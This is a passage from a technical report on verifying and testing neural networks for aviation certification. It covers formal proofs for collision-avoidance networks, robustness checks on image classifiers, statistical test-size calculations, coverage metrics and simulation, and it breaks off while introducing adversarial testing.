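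A counterexample can reveal a fault in either the network or the property. The 35 networks that broke the second property tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Reviewers later judged this acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. In the "weak left" case, the network was wrong. It disagreed with the original table, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain it. People have a reason to check the property when they find a counterexample, but not when a proof succeeds, so a property that demands too little can easily go unnoticed.

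Ten separate rules also leave many encounters uncovered. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) derived their requirement more systematically. For each advisory, they defined the region of encounters in which it is safe to give, using straight-line borders that Reluplex could handle. They then checked whether networks they had trained for a simplified collision-avoidance policy ever gave an advisory outside its region, and found thousands of unsafe counterexamples.

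A check can cover the entire operational design domain (ODD) when a network has only five inputs. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* defines the ODD as distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, own-aircraft speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The method divides this space into five-dimensional boxes and checks the network's stability in each. A stable network gives consistent advice in similar encounters, but that advice could still be wrong.

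All these properties concern one advisory at a time. Whether a series of advisories keeps two aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move.

### Boeing's collision-avoidance network

Boeing's developers used reinforcement learning to train their network by trial and error in a simulator, without a table to imitate. The network lost points for coming within 2,000 metres of another aircraft and gained them for returning to its route. It has eight inputs, two layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees per second in either direction. Boeing had already tried it in a controlled flight experiment with two light aircraft.

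Engineers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing then analysed the network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They wanted to know whether it keeps the aircraft 2,000 metres apart. Proving this for a whole flight would have required following both aircraft through time, so they checked the critical moment instead. When the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, the distance $d$ between them must not be shrinking. If both fly at speed $v$, the distance changes at the rate

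$$\dot d = v\left[\cos(\beta - \psi) - \cos(\beta - \omega\,\Delta t)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the angle to the intruder, $\psi$ is the difference between the two headings, $\omega$ is the turn rate that the network chooses, and $\Delta t$ is one second. Between 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine falls as the angle grows. If both angles in the formula lie in that range, the distance does not shrink as long as $\omega\,\Delta t \le \psi$. The requirement has become a simple limit on the network's output, which Marabou can check. The engineers considered only heading differences of less than 3 degrees, because beyond that no turn the network could choose would change the outcome.

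The analysis found counterexamples at every intruder angle tested. The aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance, as Cofer (2023) summarises the finding in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The analysis also showed that the aircraft always turns away if the two are flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But the network behaved as expected in only one of six typical encounters, which included a head-on approach and an overtaking intruder. The likely cause is that the simulator rarely produced encounters right at the 2,000-metre boundary, so the network was trained on few of them.

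The positive result holds only at the angles to the destination that the engineers chose. One of the eight inputs equals another multiplied by the sine of this angle, which is also an input, and Marabou accepts only linear relationships. The engineers therefore fixed the angle at one value in each analysis. The counterexamples still stand, because one bad case is enough to refute a requirement.

### Proving an error bound region by region

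When a network replaces a known function, that function can serve as the specification. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace uses this approach for networks with few inputs and known input ranges. The method divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in each region. The solver uses abstract interpretation, the theory behind bound propagation. If a proof fails, the method samples or generates more data, divides the region further, and tries again.

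Suppose that in some region the correct value lies between 5.0 and 5.2, and a verifier proves that the network's output lies between 4.9 and 5.3. The error is then at most 0.3. If the requirement allows only 0.2, the proof fails, though the real error may be tiny. In a smaller region, both ranges shrink and the proof may succeed.

If verification succeeds across the whole operational design domain (ODD), the result is stronger than an ordinary test score. An error that never exceeds 0.2 cannot average more than 0.2, however often each input occurs. The bound therefore holds for every operational profile within the ODD, so nobody has to estimate the profile.

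Collins has demonstrated the method on an avionics function, but it becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives a thousand regions for three inputs and a billion for nine. Dividing only the difficult regions helps, though probably not enough for an image with thousands of pixels.

Estimating the distance an aircraft needs to stop is another aviation function of this type. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk at Airbus, applies abstract interpretation to neural networks that make this estimate.

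### Bearing life

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023, studied a network that is harder to verify. This deep convolutional network uses a series of measurements over time to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates.

Engineers learn a bearing's true remaining life only when it wears out, so nobody has a formula for the correct estimate. But engineers do know some requirements that any sensible estimate must meet, and Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) turned two of them into formal properties in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. Stability means that small changes in the measurements should not change the estimate much. Monotonicity concerns the trend of a condition indicator over a window of time,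 and the idea is that signs of growing damage should not lengthen the estimated life.

Such properties should hold for every possible series of measurements, but the tools could not prove this. Kirov and colleagues therefore checked local versions around the points of the test dataset, using abstract interpretation for proofs and simulation to look for counterexamples. Their numerical results suggest that the approach is practical. However, they did not prove that properties that hold around these points hold everywhere, and they left both the evidence for this generalization and a bound on the resulting error to future work. EASA judged that formal methods can contribute to several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better.

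Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou to check local robustness in networks that detect faults on board a satellite.

### Describing the ODD when inputs depend on each other

Even when a component has only a few numerical inputs, engineers have to choose the set of inputs over which to prove a property. They usually let each input range between its smallest and largest values in the training data, in any combination. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* objects that this treats the inputs as independent, whereas sensor readings on an aircraft are often strongly correlated. A verifier may then report a counterexample that combines, say, sea-level air pressure with an altitude of 10,000 metres, which has no value for certification because it lies outside the ODD.

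Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest set that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two of its own points. Current verifiers can handle the hull directly because linear constraints describe it. Using the hull can make a requirement provable. The small network from the worked proof outputs the distance between its two inputs, each of which lies between 0 and 1. The requirement that the output stay below 0.5 does not hold for all such inputs, since the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. But if the inputs are readings from two sensors that never differ by more than 0.1, the convex hull contains only pairs that differ by at most 0.1, so the output never exceeds 0.1 and the requirement holds.

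The hull is still an approximation. Air pressure falls along a curve as altitude rises, so straight lines between recorded points pass through combinations of the two that never occur, and some false counterexamples will remain. The more serious risk is that the data omit a rare but real condition, in which case the hull omits it too and the proof does not cover it.

### Small changes to camera images

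In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Boeing and Imperial College London applied one verifier, Venus, to two very different networks. Comparing the results shows the effect of image inputs. They first checked a network with eight inputs and 256 hidden neurons that decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because of a vehicle on the ground. Venus answered every query about this network in less than a second.

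The other network classifies colour images of 255 by 255 pixels and has about 100,000 neurons. Kouvaros and colleagues chose 20 images and ran Venus for up to two hours on each. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.0001, Venus proved all 20 robust, taking about 40 minutes per image. At 0.001 it proved 6, refuted 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01 it proved none and refuted 10. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step, which is too small to matter in practice.

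Airbus obtained more useful results by using a smaller network and more realistic changes. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) analysed a prototype that labels what is seen from a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and takes grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and Marabou was used to check how far those images could change before the label changed.

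The team considered three types of change to the image. Noise alters each pixel independently, so the verifier must handle 1,024 unknowns. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change stretches or compresses all the pixel values around an average, so each involves one unknown. To use an ordinary verifier for brightness and contrast, they added a layer in front of the network that produces the altered image from that one number.

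| Type of change | Largest change allowed | Images | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise rows exclude 48 images whose analysis took more than 80 hours. The network tolerates large changes in brightness, but noise of 0.1 can make it give a wrong answer on at least three quarters of the images. The result for noise of 0.05 is less clear because Marabou left almost half of the images unresolved. Elboher and colleagues find the pattern somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable, while engineers can partly control camera noise.

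These proofs are about a realistic prototype, but they cover little of what happens on a taxiway. For each image, the brightness proof covers a single line of variations through a space with 1,024 dimensions. It does not cover a shadow across half of a vehicle or the same vehicle seen from another angle, and it does not help with the 197 images that the network already got wrong.

### Steering between recorded conditions

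*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) replaces uniform brightness changes with changes in weather and lighting. Its four networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons, steer a simulated car from camera images, two on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. For each road, one network was trained only on clear conditions and the other also on fog, night and low sun.

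The simulator can produce a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position. The researchers then blend the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The only unknown is again the strength $s$. Its range is divided into 16 parts, and CROWN bounds how far the steering can move from its value in the clear image.

The width of the lane determines the permitted steering deviation. A centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At speed $v$ and with wheelbase $L$, a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ moves the car sideways by about $v^2T^2\Delta\delta/(2L)$ in $T$ seconds. The car travels at 20 miles per hour, and the researchers set $T$ to 1.85 seconds, based on when cars began to leave the lane in their highway tests. An error of 0.84 degrees then brings the side of the car to the edge of the lane. They certify a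 network if its average deviation over the route stays below this limit, even when the strength of the fog varies arbitrarily from place to place.

The study covers 12 combinations of network, road and condition, excluding clear conditions, where there is nothing to prove. CROWN certified five, and the simulated car stayed in its lane in all five. It did not certify the other seven, and the car left its lane in five of them. In the remaining two, the researchers found patterns of varying fog or darkness that actually push the average beyond the limit, though no test drive would contain them.

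For the arterial network trained only on clear images, the average deviation in fog was 69% of the limit at full strength but 101% at 41% strength. In low sun, it was 37% of the limit at full strength and 187% at 60% strength. A check at full strength alone would have passed both cases. Ghalan and colleagues use the deviations above the limit at partial strength to explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. But the test drives used full-strength fog and sun, where the computed average was within the limit, so something else must have gone wrong, possibly a dangerous error on a single bend that was hidden by averaging over the route. The certificate therefore covers only average steering and doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

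It is also unclear whether a blended image resembles real fog of medium density. An image can look right to a person and still be a poor substitute for the real condition. The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's.

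### What a faster solver cannot fix

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the main limit is now describing disturbances mathematically, rather than solving the resulting problem. The same difficulty applies to perception in general. A landing system's network might be required to find the runway in any picture that contains one, but the set of pictures with a runway has no formal definition, and neither does the set of images with a No Entry sign. Even an infinitely fast solver would therefore only let engineers prove properties of chosen pictures and small changes to them.

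A model of the camera can partly avoid this problem. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) verifies a landing network over regions of the aircraft's position and orientation instead of changes to pixels. If geometry determines where the runway's edges appear in the image, each region corresponds to a precise set of images. The paper can therefore state a requirement in terms that a pilot would recognise. But the proof applies only to images that the camera model can produce, and rain, worn paint and glare are much harder to model than straight lines.

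Cofer considers proof practical only for networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and maximum, and explicitly excludes images. He thinks certification of such simple networks may be possible even at level A. Machine learning is least necessary for the functions where proof works best, because, as he points out, they usually have conventional alternatives and the network mainly saves memory or computing time.

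| Kind of requirement | Suited to proof? |
|---|---|
| A rule over ranges of a few measured quantities | Yes |
| A maximum error compared with a known function or table | Yes, if there are few inputs |
| Monotonicity, or a limit on how fast the output changes | Yes for small networks, and for larger ones if the design guarantees it |
| A stable answer around recorded examples | Yes, for small or simple changes, but only around those examples |
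| Correct recognition of an object in every image within the ODD | No, because nobody can define the set of images |
| A maximum failure rate, such as one missed sign in ten | Not by these methods alone, because it depends on the operational profile |

Very large models are hard to verify both because of their size and because their requirements are hard to define. Verifiers already struggle with the small vision transformers in the 2026 competition, and large language models have billions of parameters. "The answer is accurate" is even harder to express as an inequality than "there is a runway". Engineers can train a small network to imitate a large one, as Ghalan and colleagues did, and verify the small network, but the proof applies only to that network.

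When a system contains a very large model, engineers can mostly prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. For example, a few lines of code that cap every steering command at 5 degrees guarantee that limit for a model of any size, but the car may still steer 5 degrees in the wrong direction.

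## How much testing is enough?

Engineers test an ML component to estimate how often it will fail and to look for conditions in which it fails. Estimating the failure rate requires inputs drawn at random from the operational profile, while looking for failure conditions requires inputs spread across the whole ODD, including rare conditions. A test set that suits one purpose usually suits the other badly. If fog at dusk accounts for one sign encounter in a thousand, 15,000 random images will include about 15 examples of it. So few examples don't distort an estimate of the overall failure rate, but they reveal little about how well the detector performs in fog at dusk.

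### Tests without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each input drawn from the profile. It passes one test with probability $1-p$, and it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show that the failure probability is at most $p$, engineers run enough tests that a component failing at that rate would have only a small chance $\alpha$ of passing them all:

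$$(1-p)^n = \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05. With $p = 2\times10^{-4}$, or one failure in 5,000, the formula gives about 15,000 tests. At this confidence level, the number of tests is close to $3/p$ whenever $p$ is small.

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
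|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0002 | 14,978 | 23,024 |

The 95% means that the procedure would pass at most one in 20 of the components that exceed the limit. The probability that a particular component meets the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such components usually are.

If one test fails, engineers need about 23,700 tests to support the same limit of $2\times10^{-4}$, and if two fail, they need about 31,500. They also have to fix the test plan in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the results look good will eventually pass a component that is too unreliable. If they retrain the network to remove a failure, the count starts again from zero because the retrained network is a new one. For catastrophic failures, where the objective is one in a billion, the rule gives three billion tests, which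 is as much a problem for service experience as for testing.

### Tests with failures

Perception networks make mistakes in any large test, so engineers more often have a measured error rate $\hat p$ and want to know how far the true rate could lie above it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple answer:

$$\Pr(p - \hat p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

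With 15,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If the detector gets 300 of the images (2%) wrong, its true error rate is at most 3%. Shrinking the margin to $2\times10^{-4}$ would take about 37 million tests, roughly 2,500 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires for an upper limit of $2\times10^{-4}$.

The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one test set to the next. This variation depends on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at an error rate of 50% and only 0.0002 at one in 5,000. The zero-failure rule and an exact calculation from the binomial distribution both account for the smaller variation at low error rates, but Hoeffding's inequality does not. For 300 errors in 15,000, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 2.2%, compared with 3% from Hoeffding's inequality.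 Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for results that are not simply right or wrong, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how well a predicted box overlaps the real sign.

### Independent tests

Both formulas assume that each test result is independent of the others. Video breaks this assumption, since consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and the network tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If each recording contributes $m$ frames and the results within a recording have correlation $\rho$, statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

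$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A test set of 15,000 frames might come from 100 taxi runs, with 150 frames, or five seconds of video, from each. If the correlation between frames within a run is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 940 independent tests. If it is 0.9, they provide about as much as 110. If the detector makes no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is roughly 0.3% at the lower correlation and 2.7% at the higher, compared with 0.02% for 15,000 independent images.

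Nobody can measure the correlation between failures in a test that produced none, so it is safer to count runs rather than frames. One hundred failure-free runs show, with 95% confidence, that the detector fails on at most 3% of runs. Even this bound is optimistic if all the runs took place at one airport in the same week, because they share the same signs, paint and weather.

### The right profile

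A test set may contain extra examples of rare conditions as long as engineers then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in operation. If condition $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of real operation and the component fails in it with probability $p_i$, the overall failure probability is $\sum_i w_i p_i$. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 images in ordinary conditions and 100 mistakes on 5,000 images in fog at dusk. The raw error rate is 0.67%. If fog at dusk makes up one encounter in a thousand, it contributes about $0.001\times0.02 = 2\times10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, and ordinary conditions contribute at most $3\times10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence.

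The weights are hard to find. For EASA's MLEAP research project, Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried many ways of checking whether data are representative. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives the contractors' opinions and not the agency's position. One trial used 75,836 recordings of air traffic radio messages. Women spoke in 25% of them, although they make up 4.9% of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians. Women's share was 5.6% among the pilots in the recordings, close to the real figure of about 5%, but 50% among the controllers, compared with a reference figure of 20%. Whether the dataset looks representative therefore depends on how finely one divides it. The team found no reference figures for accents.

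The 94 million entries in the collision-avoidance data for ACAS Xu cover the range of inputs thoroughly, but the MLEAP team saw no meaningful population of real encounters to compare them with. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that almost no tools exist specifically for checking representativeness or completeness, and that an objective check would require knowing the real distribution. They recommend combining several imperfect methods with expert judgement.

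### Correct answers and fresh test data

The person or program that labels the test cases also makes mistakes. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail about 15 times in 15,000 tests, and someone has to inspect each case. A label that is wrong in the same way as a detector's answer is worse, because the test passes and nobody inspects the failure.

Without labels, testers can automatically run several systems built for the same task and examine the inputs on which they disagree. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) point out in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that separately built systems can still share the same errors. They also describe DeepGini, which finds failures with less labelling by starting with the inputs for which the network gives similar probabilities to every class. However, it misses failures in which the network is confident and wrong. The inputs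 it selects are also not a random sample, so their error rate does not directly measure the rate in operation.

Reusing a test set on new versions of a network weakens the evidence from a pass. A network with a true failure probability of $2\times10^{-4}$ has a 5% chance of passing 15,000 tests without a failure. If a team trains 20 such versions and runs each on the same images, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, assuming the versions fail on unrelated images. If the team has counted every version it tried, it can correct for this by dividing $\alpha$ by 20, which doubles the number of tests needed to about 30,000. Frames from one video must also not appear in both the training set and the test set, since the network would then be tested on near-copies of images it has already learned.

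### Guarantees from the training data

Training sets are often much larger than test sets, so a guarantee calculated from training data would be valuable. Errors on training images cannot simply go into Hoeffding's inequality, because training chose the weights to suit those very images. Generalisation bounds correct for this choice. They limit the gap between a network's average loss (its error score) on the $n$ training examples and its expected loss in operation. Their general form is

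$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $C$ measures the complexity of the family of networks that training could have produced. Apart from a factor of 2, removing $C$ gives Hoeffding's margin. Choosing among 20 versions corresponds to a $C$ of $\ln 20$, or about 3. Training chooses among vastly more.

The MLEAP team calculated such bounds for six networks that classify small pictures of clothing into ten types. The measured gaps between training and test loss were at most 0.4. The bounds on these gaps, calculated after training and valid with 95% probability, ranged from 1.2 to 147. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so most of these bounds are nearly uninformative. The team then simplified a network to about 425,000 parameters, which lowered one bound to 0.8 and reduced accuracy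 from 91% to 89%. Even this bound guarantees only that the expected loss is at most about 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of around 37%.

The results for the three aviation functions varied far more:

| Function | Parameters | Lowest and highest of four bounds after training |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | about 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
| Finding dents in photographs of aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
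| Transcribing air traffic radio | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

EASA's report estimates that getting useful bounds for the two larger networks would take more than a billion training examples. For ACAS Xu, the bounds are tight enough to show that the average error over the whole domain is within a few per cent. But the scores of the best two advisories can differ by as little as 1%, so a small average error can still produce the wrong advisory.

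An ordinary test set gives a much better guarantee here. The standard test set for the clothing pictures has 10,000 images, and if nobody has used it for tuning, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This bound needs no complexity term because the test images were not used to choose the network. Generalisation bounds may help designers compare architectures before training, though in the clothing trial they pointed to the smallest fully connected network while the tuning experiments pointed to a deeper one. Both kinds of guarantee fail if the data do not match the operational profile.

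### Counting active neurons

For exploring the ODD, engineers need some measure of what they have not yet tried. Code coverage does not work for neural networks, so researchers looked for a replacement inside the network. DeepXplore, a test generator from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that become active for at least one test input:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } t \text{ for some test input}}{\text{total number of neurons}}.$$

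The outputs are first scaled to between 0 and 1 within each layer, and the tester chooses the threshold $t$. The idea was that a neuron no test has activated might contain untested behaviour, like a line of code no test has executed.

Neuron coverage is very easy to satisfy when the threshold $t$ is low. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that 100 ordinary images activated 86% of the neurons on average when $t$ was 0, but only 1.2% when $t$ was 0.75. Later criteria were stricter. DeepGauge checks whether tests push neurons to the upper and lower ends of their ranges, and measures coverage of whole layers. DeepCover adapts the level A criterion from aviation software to examine how neurons in one layer affect those in the next.

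It matters more whether higher coverage finds more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, using two algorithms that alter images to cause errors. They added a term to these algorithms that rewards activating more neurons, and measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, only two were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As they increased the weight on coverage, the average share of altered images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 correlations.

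These experiments count deliberately altered images as defects, rather than mistakes on ordinary photographs, but the evidence for ordinary images is no better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, 2023) cites studies that found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs, even where coverage did correlate with adversarial ones. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that follows the network's gradients towards errors.

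Low coverage may still be a useful hint that the test data lack variety. The MLEAP team used it this way on a network that finds lightning damage on aircraft, and advised comparing several thresholds because no single one was clearly right. But the experiments do not support stopping testing when coverage reaches a target.

### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can instead measure coverage of the ODD, whose parameters have a physical meaning. They divide each parameter's range into bins and check whether the tests include every combination of bins. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance function that advises pilots to climb or descend.

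| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to the closest point | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins give 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft as flying level and ignoring the previous advisory cuts this to 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then removed combinations they considered irrelevant to safety. They count a vertical gap under 100 feet as a near collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second, so with ten seconds left, an aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below the other cannot come within 100 feet of its altitude.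 They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. This left 76,416 combinations.

They compared this space with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a large number of tests can still lack variety. The same rows had covered 6,455 combinations before the removals, but more than two thirds of those were later judged irrelevant. The method also lists every missing combination, and engineers can turn each one into a new test scenario.

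The first two simplifications remove 99.7% of the combinations, but they also narrow what the result covers. Testing all of the smaller space would not show how the network handles an intruder that climbs or descends, or whether successive advisories are consistent. Leaving out diverging encounters is also questionable, because they are harmless only while the aircraft keep moving apart. The tests would not catch a network that wrongly advised a pilot in such an encounter to reverse direction.

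Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a single test covers a bin. A component that fails on half the inputs in a bin has a 50% chance of passing one test there. To show with 95% confidence that a component fails on at most a tenth of the inputs in each bin, a tester needs 29 failure-free tests per bin, or about 2.2 million tests for all 76,416 bins. For a function with as few inputs as this one, a formal proof for each bin may be better.

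With more parameters, testing every combination soon becomes impossible. An easier goal is to include every pair of values at least once. The ODD of Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign detector has 1,296 combinations, but 25 well-chosen images can include every pair. Those images would include snow at every airport and at every distance, but they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when snow, low sun and a long distance are combined. Marijan and Gotlieb note that faults in real systems often involve more than two factors.

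Testing every bin equally also means that the test set no longer follows the operational profile. Its failure rate is not a valid estimate of the failure rate in operation unless engineers weight each bin by how often it occurs. In practice, they need either a random sample to estimate the failure rate and a varied set of conditions to find failures, or one test set with reliable weights.

### Tests that compare outputs

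To fill all these bins, testers need the correct answers for many unusual inputs. Metamorphic testing avoids this need by checking whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. If a tester shifts an image 20 pixels to the left, the model's box around the sign should also move 20 pixels to the left. If the tester darkens the image slightly, the box should stay where it is. Neither test requires anyone to mark the sign's position.

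DeepTest applied metamorphic testing to networks that steer a car, using image changes such as blurring, scaling and contrast adjustment. DeepRoad used a generative network to turn clear road scenes into rainy or snowy ones, which should leave the correct steering angle nearly unchanged. Such tests can reveal inconsistency on any number of unlabelled images. But a detector that never reports a sign passes all of them, because its output never changes. Metamorphic tests can therefore supplement labelled tests but cannot replace them.

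The altered images must also be believable. Marijan and Gotlieb report that researchers found DeepTest's images too unrealistic for testing real systems. Writing good rules also takes effort, because each rule holds only within limits. Darkening an image slightly should not matter, but darkening it enough makes the sign invisible.

### Tests in simulation

A simulator solves several of these problems. It provides the correct answer for every image and lets engineers test dangerous encounters safely. It can produce any combination of conditions, so engineers can use it to fill gaps in ODD coverage, and they can run millions of tests cheaply. How much they learn about the real component depends on how closely its behaviour in the simulator matches its behaviour in the real world.

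One way to measure realism is to compare the images themselves. Harel-Canada and colleagues judged naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which runs two sets of images through a standard network and compares the statistics of its internal outputs. A small distance means that these statistics are similar for both sets, but the network under test may react to other details, as the steering networks of Ghalan and colleagues did with artificial fog.

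It is more informative to run the component on matched pairs. Engineers record a real scene, recreate it in the simulator, and check whether the component succeeds on both versions or fails on both. Let $d$ be the probability that the two results differ. Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or counts as a difference, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

This inequality limits how much simulated tests can count as evidence. Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of $2\times10^{-4}$ and the component passes a billion simulated tests. Engineers still have to show that $d$ is below $2\times10^{-4}$, which by the zero-failure rule takes about 15,000 independent real scenes, each with a simulated twin. They could have used those real scenes to test the component directly.

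Simulation saves more real tests when failures are common. Suppose a detector fails on 5% of real images, and its results on a real image and its simulated counterpart differ in 1% of pairs. Engineers can estimate the failure rate from many simulated images and use the pairs only to correct that estimate. They then need about a fifth as many real images for the same precision, because the difference between paired results varies less than the results themselves.

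The gap between simulation and reality is also easier to close for functions with numerical inputs. A simulator for collision avoidance has to reproduce aircraft motion and sensor errors, which engineers can measure, while a simulator for a camera has to reproduce details such as the appearance of wet tarmac. However, the MLEAP team noted that ACAS Xu networks learn from exact values, while a drone's sensors would supply imprecise ones.

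Delseny and colleagues listed credit for simulated tests as an open problem in 2021, and the arithmetic suggests that the credit should depend on the claim. A simulated failure is worth investigating whatever the value of $d$, and engineers can often try to reproduce it with a real camera. A simulated success in a rare condition counts towards ODD coverage because it shows that the condition has been tried. It counts as evidence for a failure rate only to the extent that simulated and real tests have agreed in similar conditions.

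## What does adversarial testing show, and what does a failed attack mean?

Random tests rarely hit a failure that needs an unusual combination of conditions, and tests spread across the ODD try only a few points in each part of it. Adversarial testing uses the result of each test to choose the next input. The tester defines a failure score that rises as the component gets closer to a mistake, and a program searches for the allowed input with the highest score:

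$$\max_{z}\ L(f(z), c)\quad\text{such that}\quad d(x,z)\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image whose correct class is $c$, $z$ is an altered version of $x$, $f$ is the network, $L$ is the failure score, and $d$ measures how much $x$ and $z$ differ. A simple choice for $L$ is the network's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class, which is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

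An adversarial search and a verifier work on the same problem, but the search can handle much larger networks because only the verifier has to prove that no higher score exists.

### Searching with and without gradients

The most common method for images is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original image or from a random image within the allowed distance.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the failure score would respond to a small change in each pixel.
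3. Change every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the score.
4. If any pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the network gives a wrong answer or the steps run out.

The small network from the worked proof outputs the distance between its two inputs. Suppose the output should never exceed 0.5, and the search starts at the inputs 0.6 and 0.5, where the output is 0.1. Raising the first input and lowering the second both increase the output, so changing each input by 0.1 per step takes the output to 0.3, 0.5 and then 0.7, which is a counterexample. But if both inputs start at 0.5, neither ReLU neuron is active, so the software calculates a gradient of zero and the search stays where it started, missing the counterexample.

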